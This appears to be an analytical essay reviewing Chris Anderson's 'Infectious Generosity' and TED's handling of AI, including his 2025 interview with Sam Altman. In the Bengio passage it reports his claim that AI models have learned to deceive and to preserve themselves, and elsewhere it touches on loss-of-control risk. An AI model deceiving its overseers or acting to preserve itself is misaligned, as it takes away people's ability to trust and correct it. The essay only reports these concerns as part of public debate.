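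*Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (Dwyer, Brady, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports the main results. On average, participants spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 in donations to charity. Big Think gives higher shares, 68 per cent and about a fifth, probably because it calculated them from the roughly $9,000 each participant reported spending rather than the full amount they received.

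The $1,700 is more impressive than the $6,400, because the researchers included in the larger figure any spending that benefited somebody else, even if the buyer enjoyed it too. Taking friends to dinner counted, and so did a family trip to Disney World. Most people with families spend a good deal of their ordinary income this way without thinking of it as generosity.

### Did an audience make people more generous?

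The researchers had predicted that people would give more if others were watching. They registered this prediction before the experiment, which stopped them from quietly changing it later. The prediction was wrong, as the public and private groups spent similar amounts on others. Dunn told Anderson that publicity "did not matter".

That is a little too strong for charity. According to Big Think, the public group gave 23 per cent to charity and the private group 15 per cent, a difference that just missed statistical significance. With groups of 100, a gap that large could be chance, but if it is real, publicity raised donations by about half. The experiment shows that people give a lot without a public audience, but it doesn't rule out that an audience affects how much they give.

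The private group was also observed to some extent. Its members knew that researchers would read about every purchase, and the head of TED had announced the gift to them in a video. Anyone who spent all $10,000 on clothes would have had to report it.

Publicity may have made giving less enjoyable. Stenlund and colleagues found that the public group got about 0.2 points less happiness from gifts and 0.3 points less from donations, on a five-point scale. They suggest that people enjoy giving more when they feel free not to give. This counts against the book's case for making generosity visible, though the finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating.

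### What a windfall can show

Anderson pointed out to Dunn that people usually give at most 2 to 4 per cent of their income to charity, and asked why the recipients had given so much more. Dunn answered that the money was a gift. Several recipients had told Anderson that they "felt seen" and wanted others to feel the same, and that they wouldn't have given away a lottery prize this way.

They may be right, but the experiment had no lottery group, which Anderson later regretted. Another study, *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues, 2021), suggests that windfalls in general make people generous. It asked people to decide how much of a possible lottery prize they would donate. For a prize of €1,000 they pledged about 20 per cent, slightly more than the 17 per cent that Anderson's recipients gave to charity, even though nobody had been kind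 to them first. The comparison is loose, since promising part of a prize you may never win is easier than handing over money you have. The share also fell as the prize grew, so it might have been lower at €10,000. Still, the study is reason enough to doubt that the donors' kindness explains most of the result.

Other features of the experiment also pushed people towards giving. Recipients had to spend the $10,000 by May, which made giving an easier decision than it is for a family choosing between charity and its savings. They were volunteers who had answered a tweet from TED, 85 per cent had a degree, and on average they leaned to the left. Their behaviour is a poor guide to what an ordinary household does with its salary.

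The result is more useful as evidence against the cynical view that people are generous only when they can easily afford it. In Kenya, Indonesia and Brazil, the money was worth more than a year's income on average, and people spent as much of it on others as people in the rich countries did, though less went to charity.

### Happiness, for givers and receivers

The book also says that giving will make the giver happy. In Dunn's first experiment on this, published in 2008, students received $5 or $20, and those told to spend it on others were happier by the evening. In a larger replication, *Prosocial spending encourages happiness*, the original analysis no longer showed a significant difference, but a more direct measure of happiness did.

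In the $10,000 experiment, donations and gifts were among the purchases that made people happiest, along with experiences such as trips and meals out. Each person made 16 purchases on average, so the researchers could compare a person's donations with the same person's other spending. Cheerful people donating more therefore can't be the whole explanation. But people chose what to buy, and presumably donated when they expected to enjoy it, so someone who gives out of duty might get less happiness from it.

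The evidence that the money made its recipients happier is stronger, because they were chosen at random. The gains lasted at least six months and were larger for poorer people. Dunn told Anderson that the donors had created 225 times as much happiness as they could have bought for themselves. They surely did create more, but the number is shaky. *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function*, a commentary, explains that the donors' side of the comparison comes from earlier research. Another difficulty, which the title refers to, is that nobody knows how people turn feelings into scores, so one point on a scale may mean more to one person than to another.

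### Is generosity infectious?

The study did not test the claim in the book's title, that generosity is infectious. The researchers recorded what the 200 recipients did, but not whether the people they helped then helped others, or whether the public group's tweets led strangers to give.

As a rough calculation, suppose everyone who benefits from a gift passes on 64 per cent of its value, as the recipients did on the broadest definition. Then $10,000 leads to $6,400, then about $4,100, then $2,600, and the whole chain adds up to about $28,000. If people pass on only the 17 per cent that went to charity, the total is about $12,000. Either would be a good return on a gift, but the giving shrinks at every step. For generosity to spread as Anderson hopes, it has to move people who only hear about it. The barber shows that this can happen, but a book of inspiring stories can't show how often,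 because it leaves out the kind acts that nobody copied.

Trade reviewers were friendlier. Kirkus Reviews gave *Infectious Generosity* a starred review and praised its "remarkably straightforward remedy" for an age of monetised anger. Publishers Weekly called it uplifting.

Anderson himself raised a sharper objection with Dunn, taken from the psychologist Paul Bloom's book *Against Empathy*. Giving feels best when you can see the person you are helping, but the people you can see are often not the ones your money would help most. Dunn replied that charities which do a lot of good should make their results vivid to donors. Anderson's advice is to use reason to choose a charity and then get to know the people it helps, so that you keep giving. He also tells readers not to get stuck looking for the best use of their money when a good one will do. That last advice is sensible for someone who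 would otherwise give nothing, but it sacrifices too much good for someone who is going to give anyway, since some charities do many times more good per dollar than others.

### The pledge

The book's most concrete proposal is a pledge to give money to charity. Giving What We Can, a charity launched in 2009 by the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, asks people to promise 10 per cent of their income to effective charities. More than 8,000 had done so by January 2024. Anderson pointed out that income is a small part of what very rich people have, and at his suggestion the charity added a version based on wealth. According to Giving What We Can's *Head of TED Chris Anderson signs new "Wealth Pledge"* (2024), he and his wife committed to give 10 per cent of their income or 2.5 per cent of their net worth each year, whichever is higher, for the rest of their lives.

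Take a household with an income of $100,000 and a net worth of $800,000:

- Ten per cent of its income is $10,000.
- 2.5 per cent of its net worth is $20,000.
- It gives the higher amount, $20,000, which is a fifth of its income.

The wealth rule applies once a household's wealth exceeds four times its annual income. This includes many people who aren't rich in the ordinary sense. A retired couple with an income of $40,000 and a house worth $800,000 would owe half their income. MacAskill said the option was for "those for whom it is appropriate", which presumably excludes such a couple.

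For the very rich, though, the pledge is quite easy to keep. Someone with $1bn would give $25m a year, but if the fortune earned 5 per cent after tax, it would still grow by about $25m a year before living expenses, so a billionaire could keep the pledge for life and die richer. Still, $25m is far more than the person would give under a pledge of 10 per cent of income if their wealth were in shares that pay no dividend.

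Anderson was once in that position. When his Future shares peaked in 2000, the pledge would have required him to give away that year 2.5 per cent of their value, or about £7.5m, but he had promised not to sell any of them. Eighteen months later, 2.5 per cent of their value was about £150,000.

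## Putting artificial intelligence on the TED stage

In Anderson's last years as curator, TED devoted more and more of its programme to artificial intelligence and AI risk, the possibility that AI causes serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Anderson was interested in the subject before ChatGPT, writing in *Not Machines Plural, Machine Singular* (2015) that thinking is humanity's "super-power" and that building something with far more of it would be "a very big deal".

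That year the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke on the subject at TED's main conference. As Haas (2015) recounts in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom cited polls of researchers that pointed to such machines arriving by 2040 or 2050. He also argued that people exaggerate the difference in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein, which is small on any scale that includes what machines might become. The writer and podcaster Sam Harris gave a similar warning at TEDSummit, a separate TED event, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (Harris, 2016), which has had more than 6 million views on TED's site. Both men were discussing machines that didn't exist yet, so no company had a product to defend.

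### The session of April 2023

ChatGPT was less than five months old when TED2023 opened in Vancouver, and Anderson gave AI a session of its own. He told the audience that AI was "as significant as the advent of the internet", according to MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson*. Cool Hunting's *TED 2023* (2023) describes six speakers, in this order:

1. Greg Brockman, co-founder of OpenAI, showed ChatGPT suggesting a meal, filling a shopping basket and tweeting about it.
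2. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, said AI systems lacked common sense and human values.
3. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, called for a global body to oversee AI.
4. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has worked on AI risk since 2001, said that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.
5. Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, urged America and its allies to adopt military AI faster than their adversaries.
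6. Sal Khan showed a tutor that Khan Academy had built with OpenAI.

The order of speakers favoured OpenAI. Brockman spoke before the critics, so he never had to answer them on stage, and Khan closed the session with a hopeful use of OpenAI's technology. But after Brockman's demonstration, Anderson pointed out that AI systems develop abilities their makers don't predict, and asked him why there wasn't "a huge risk of something truly terrible emerging". Brockman defended testing the technology on the public. He said OpenAI had mainly feared that people would use it for misinformation, but the most common abuse turned out to be Viagra spam. That example did little to address the concern about abilities that nobody planned.

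Yudkowsky was a late addition. Speaking on Tuesday, he tells the audience in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he heard on Friday that he was needed, and that he has six minutes and no slides. TED normally starts preparing its speakers six months ahead, so Anderson must have badly wanted this view in the programme.

The short notice and six-minute slot weakened Yudkowsky's argument, though. He said that nobody understands how modern AI systems work, and that people won't get a second try if the first dangerous one goes wrong. He wanted an international ban on large training runs that countries would enforce even at the risk of war. His conclusion was the most alarming of the morning and the least supported. He said he had no time to explain why current methods can't produce an AI that likes people or follows orders, which is the step a sceptic would most want to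 hear.

Most of the audience raised their hands when asked whether AI excited them, and most did so again when asked whether it scared them. Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) reports the vote and notes that the early talks paid less attention to jobs and to the chance that AI would mostly benefit people who were already rich and powerful. A programme with both enthusiasts and doomsayers can still leave out much of what worries ordinary people.

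### Who speaks, and for how long

The table sorts the AI speakers at two conferences by their main role. The names come from TED's lists of talks, press reports and the speaker biographies that the University of Limerick (2023) published for a local rebroadcast.

| | Build AI | Warn about it | Study or use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED2023 | 4: Brockman, Wang, Tom Graham, Imran Chaudhri | 2: Marcus, Yudkowsky | 5: Choi, Khan, Karen Bakker, K Allado-McDowell, Refik Anadol |
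| TED2025 | 4: Sam Altman, Palmer Luckey, Eric Schmidt, Google's presenter | 3: Yoshua Bengio, Carole Cadwalladr, Tristan Harris | 3: Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, Avni Patel Thompson, Salome Agbaroji |

These are minimum figures. TED2025 had 88 talks, and Axios' *AI is already everywhere* (2025) found that AI came up even in talks about nature and family. TED2023 had a session on AI and art, with five speakers according to TED (2023). The table probably includes two of them, Allado-McDowell, who wrote a novel with the language model GPT-3, and Anadol. Both appear in Axios' *When humans and machines share a canvas* (2023). Some of the sorting is also debatable. Choi could count as a critic, which would make 2023 four against three. Schmidt, who used to run Google, is more of an advocate for AI than a builder of it.

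Builders slightly outnumbered critics in both years, but the gap in speaking time was larger. According to the running times in TED's *Artificial intelligence* playlist, the four builders in 2023 had 67 minutes and the two critics had under 25. In 2025, two of the builders, Altman and Schmidt, had 73 minutes, while the three critics together had about 47, the same as Altman alone.

But the builders spent much of their time on stage answering questions. Altman and Brockman had to respond to Anderson, while Bengio, Cadwalladr and Tristan Harris could each make a case without interruption. A solo talk suits a speaker with an argument to make, and Anderson's coaching method is meant to make such talks persuasive. An interview is better for someone with power, who could choose which subjects to avoid in a solo talk. On that view, Anderson gave most of these speakers the right format, and the running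 times exaggerate TED's tilt towards the industry.

Anderson also improved the speaking order in 2025. The opening session covered what TED's blog called "techno-authoritarianism" and "the existential threat of superhuman AI", and Altman appeared on the final day. By then Anderson could put the critics' arguments to Altman, and he raised all three.

AI was less prominent in the opening of TED2026, whose theme was "All of Us". Malala Yousafzai, the campaigner for girls' education, gave the first talk, according to Jump Associates' *Lessons from TED 2026* (2026). The second day dealt with "the promise and peril of AI", in the words of TED's *Bold ideas, big stakes* (2026). Anderson no longer chose everything himself, and four guest curators, including Khan and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, supplied talks for that day.

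The theme for TED2027 is "Our terrifying, exhilarating future", which is close to how the audience voted in 2023. TED (2026) promises technologists, scientists, and "builders and visionaries". The announcement doesn't mention critics, but it is an advertisement for tickets, and the programme may well include some.

### Forty-seven minutes with Sam Altman

Anderson interviewed Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 11 April 2025. The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI* (2025) shows that Anderson began by praising OpenAI's "crazy, insane new models" and presenting pictures he had made with them. One was a cartoon of Charlie Brown wondering whether he was an AI. Anderson remarked that it looked like theft, since OpenAI had no deal with the owners of *Peanuts*. The audience applauded, and Altman told them they could clap all they wanted.

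Anderson then raised a complaint from Cadwalladr, an investigative journalist. In the opening session she had shown ChatGPT writing a talk in her style, and said she had never agreed to it. He asked whether people should be paid when a user names them in a prompt. Altman replied that OpenAI's image tool does not allow users to copy a named living artist, though they can copy a studio or an art movement. He thought a system in which artists opt in and share the revenue was worth exploring.

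This didn't address Cadwalladr's complaint, which was about text. Altman didn't promise to pay anyone either. Anderson came back to payment several times, but he limited the question to names in prompts and left out the larger dispute over whether AI companies may train on people's work without permission. He then changed the subject to open-source models.

Anderson accidentally prompted the most widely repeated news from the interview. He revealed that Altman had told him backstage about something doubling in a few weeks, and Altman pointed out that this had been a private remark. Nuñez (2025), in *Sam Altman at TED 2025*, reported that OpenAI had reached 800 million weekly users. In the transcript, Altman gives the last public figure as 500 million, and the doubling seems to refer to computing power. The 800 million may come from his later remark that about 10 per cent of the world used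 OpenAI's systems.

Anderson's best questions were about safety. He asked how many people had left OpenAI's safety team, and why. Altman said he didn't know the exact number, that people held different views, and that he would point to the company's track record. "Track record isn't the issue", Anderson replied, because the fear is about systems far more powerful than the ones OpenAI has already released. He was right to object, since a good record with weak systems is only weak evidence about strong ones. Altman agreed that the stakes were rising and said OpenAI learns by releasing systems while mistakes still do little harm. He never explained why the safety staff had left, and Anderson moved on to the definition of artificial general intelligence.

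Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, had warned at the same conference about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In *The catastrophic risks of AI*, Bengio (2025) argued that AI models had already learned to deceive and to preserve themselves. When Anderson asked how OpenAI could release agents safely, Altman answered that "a good product is a safe product", since nobody will use an agent that might empty their bank account. This argument works when the customer bears the harm, but not when the customer wants an agent to hurt other people. Anderson made this point and asked what OpenAI would refuse to release. Altman referred him to the company's preparedness framework, its policy for testing dangerous abilities, but didn't name anything it ruled out.

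Anderson pressed Altman least on regulation. Altman had told the US Senate that a new agency should license advanced AI. Asked whether he still believed this, he said he had "learned more about how the government works" and no longer thought it was quite the right policy. He still wanted outside testing of very advanced models, perhaps under rules that the companies wrote themselves. Anderson then joked about the two meanings of "agency" instead of asking the obvious next question, whether the testers could block a release.

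### Power, and the question of slowing down

To challenge Altman about his power, Anderson had asked one of OpenAI's own models for the most penetrating question he could put to him, and it suggested asking who had given Altman the moral authority to reshape the destiny of the species. Altman asked Anderson how he would answer it. Anderson said he didn't know, and asked about Altman's core values instead. Altman replied mostly with OpenAI's goals. *Chris Anderson interviews Sam Altman at TED 2025*, a blog post, notes this switch and describes Altman as guarded on much of what mattered.

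Anderson then showed a picture of the Ring of Power from *The Lord of the Rings*, because Elon Musk had accused Altman of letting it corrupt him. Altman asked for an example. Anderson mentioned OpenAI's move towards becoming a for-profit company, but added at once that he didn't think money was Altman's motive. He worried more that competition "makes it impossible to develop at the right pace".

*OpenAI #13*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, faults Anderson here because he "proactively pulls the punch". It lists seven other examples he could have used. For instance, Altman had long said it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him, then overturned its decision when it did. OpenAI had also promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on controlling superhuman AI and, according to the commentary, never delivered it before dissolving the team. Altman had practically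 invited such a list, but Anderson either hadn't prepared one or didn't want to read it out to a guest.

Anderson recovered by asking Altman whether he would press a button that would probably give his young son an unbelievably good life but had a 10 per cent chance of destroying him. Altman said no, and that he didn't feel he was doing this with his work. Even *OpenAI #13* praised the question. But it needed a follow-up, and Anderson didn't ask what chance of disaster Altman does accept or what he thinks the chance is now.

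Finally, Anderson turned to Tristan Harris (2025), who had warned in *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation* against repeating the mistakes of social media. Harris thought the belief that AI is inevitable was driving a dangerous race. Anderson asked whether companies could agree to slow down, and whether Altman would attend a small summit to set safety limits for the whole world. Altman said companies already delay things when they aren't safe enough. According to *OpenAI #13*, he agreed to the summit in passing, but he said he was "much more interested in what our hundreds of millions of users want". Anderson objected that large crowds can cause harm that none of their members foresee. Surveying users is a sensible way to decide how rude a chatbot may be, but engineers can't use it to determine whether a system will stay under control.

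Nuñez called the conversation the year's "most uncomfortable — and important — AI interview", and it was less comfortable than most chief executives' conference appearances. Anderson raised nearly every serious criticism that OpenAI faced at the time, in front of an audience that included many people from the industry. But he covered so many subjects that he rarely asked Altman more than two questions about any of them. The interview would probably have been better with half as many topics.

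### What Anderson thinks

During the interview, Altman told Anderson he could tell Anderson was "not a big AI fan". Anderson disagreed, saying he used AI every day and wouldn't want to live at any other time. But he said people had to hold on to their excitement without being seduced by it, because "things could go horribly wrong". He had said something similar in 2023, when he called Brockman's demonstration amazing but "really scary".

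By April 2026 he was stressing the hopeful side of AI. He told the news agency AFP, in an interview that appears in eNCA's *Exiting TED leader clings to tech optimism*, that AI used well can arguably help people "become their best selves". He said social media often brings out their worst selves, and blamed companies that make their money from advertising and so profit from keeping people on their platforms. He said the companies' algorithms do this by making the world look frightening and other people threatening.

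Anderson thinks the problem with social media is its business model. If he is right, a chatbot funded by advertising has the same problem. It might be worse, since a chatbot that stores years of conversations has far more information about its user than a news feed does. Anderson tried ChatGPT's new memory feature the day before he met Altman, and said it left him "a little bit queasy, but mainly" excited. He didn't ask how OpenAI would pay for it. TED also sells advertising, but relies on it far less than a social network does.

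Anderson doesn't appear to have taken a public position on what governments should do about AI. His questions to Altman suggest that he would like AI companies to slow down a little and agree on common limits, but there is no sign that he has endorsed a pause or a particular law, or given a numerical estimate of the chance of catastrophe. This is reasonable for a host who wants both Altman and Yudkowsky to accept his invitations, but it also means nobody can check his judgment on the question his programme has called existential.

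### Does TED go easy on the industry?

TED needs technology companies, and it has good reason not to upset the people who pay for it. Technology founders attend the conference, technology executives are among its biggest attractions, and businesses sponsor it. At TED2025, Google demonstrated its new glasses on the main stage. The consulting firm PwC, a TED partner, built an "AI Hideaway" behind a mock 1950s diner, which guests entered with a secret password, according to Corporate Event News' *Humanity Reimagined* (2025). Quillette's *Does TED Still Make Sense?* (2025), written by an attendee, puts the cheapest ticket at $12,500 and describes a large group of regulars who treat the talks as background to a networking party.

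TED quite often upset its sponsors. The first talk it released from TED2025 was Cadwalladr's attack on what she calls the "broligarchy", a new class of immensely powerful technology executives. Anderson then recorded a follow-up conversation with her for TED about companies that take other people's work. Two years earlier, he had gone out of his way to find a speaker who wanted to shut down the largest AI projects. Sponsors would have left these people out if they had controlled the programme.

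A mild influence is more plausible than crude censorship, which looks unlikely. TED wants the heads of AI companies to come back, which gives its host a reason to be polite, and Anderson ended the Altman interview by telling him that everyone there would be "cheering you on to do the right thing". A journalist who didn't need Altman to return might have read out the list of examples, but an interviewer known for doing that might never have got him on stage.

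TED's new leadership has closer ties to the AI industry. Khan, now its vision steward, also runs Khan Academy, which worked closely with OpenAI on Khan Academy's AI tutor. Someone in that position may know a great deal about AI but still find it awkward to commission a harsh talk about a business partner.

### The Khan TED Institute

The same issue arises with TED's largest new project. On 14 April 2026, during TED2026, TED announced the Khan TED Institute with Khan Academy and ETS, the non-profit organisation behind the TOEFL and GRE tests. ETS (2026) describes a higher-education programme with three parts:

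- Core subjects, including mathematics, economics, computer science, history and writing.
- Applied AI, in which students build apps, financial models and AI agents.
- Communication and leadership, which covers peer tutoring, discussion and public speaking.

Students will move on when they can show they have mastered something, however long it takes. Khan Academy will supply the learning platform and ETS its experience of measuring skills. TED will contribute its network of speakers, who will give live talks and answer questions. The partners want the whole programme to cost under $10,000, which is less than a standard ticket to TED's main conference.

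The price is attractive, but the degree's value depends largely on accreditation, the official recognition that lets an institution award degrees that employers and other universities accept. Khan Academy's *Introducing the Khan TED Institute, a New Approach to Higher Education* (2026) suggests the programme to graduates who want a second bachelor's degree, but lists accreditation among the details still to be settled. Without accreditation, students would receive only an expensive online certificate. The partners expect to open applications between April and October 2027.

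Google, Microsoft, Accenture, Bain, McKinsey and the software company Replit will help shape what the institute teaches and how it certifies skills. There is a good case for consulting employers, who know what they want from graduates, but several of these companies sell AI or advice about it. The published outline includes building AI agents but does not mention the risks that Bengio described at TED a year earlier.
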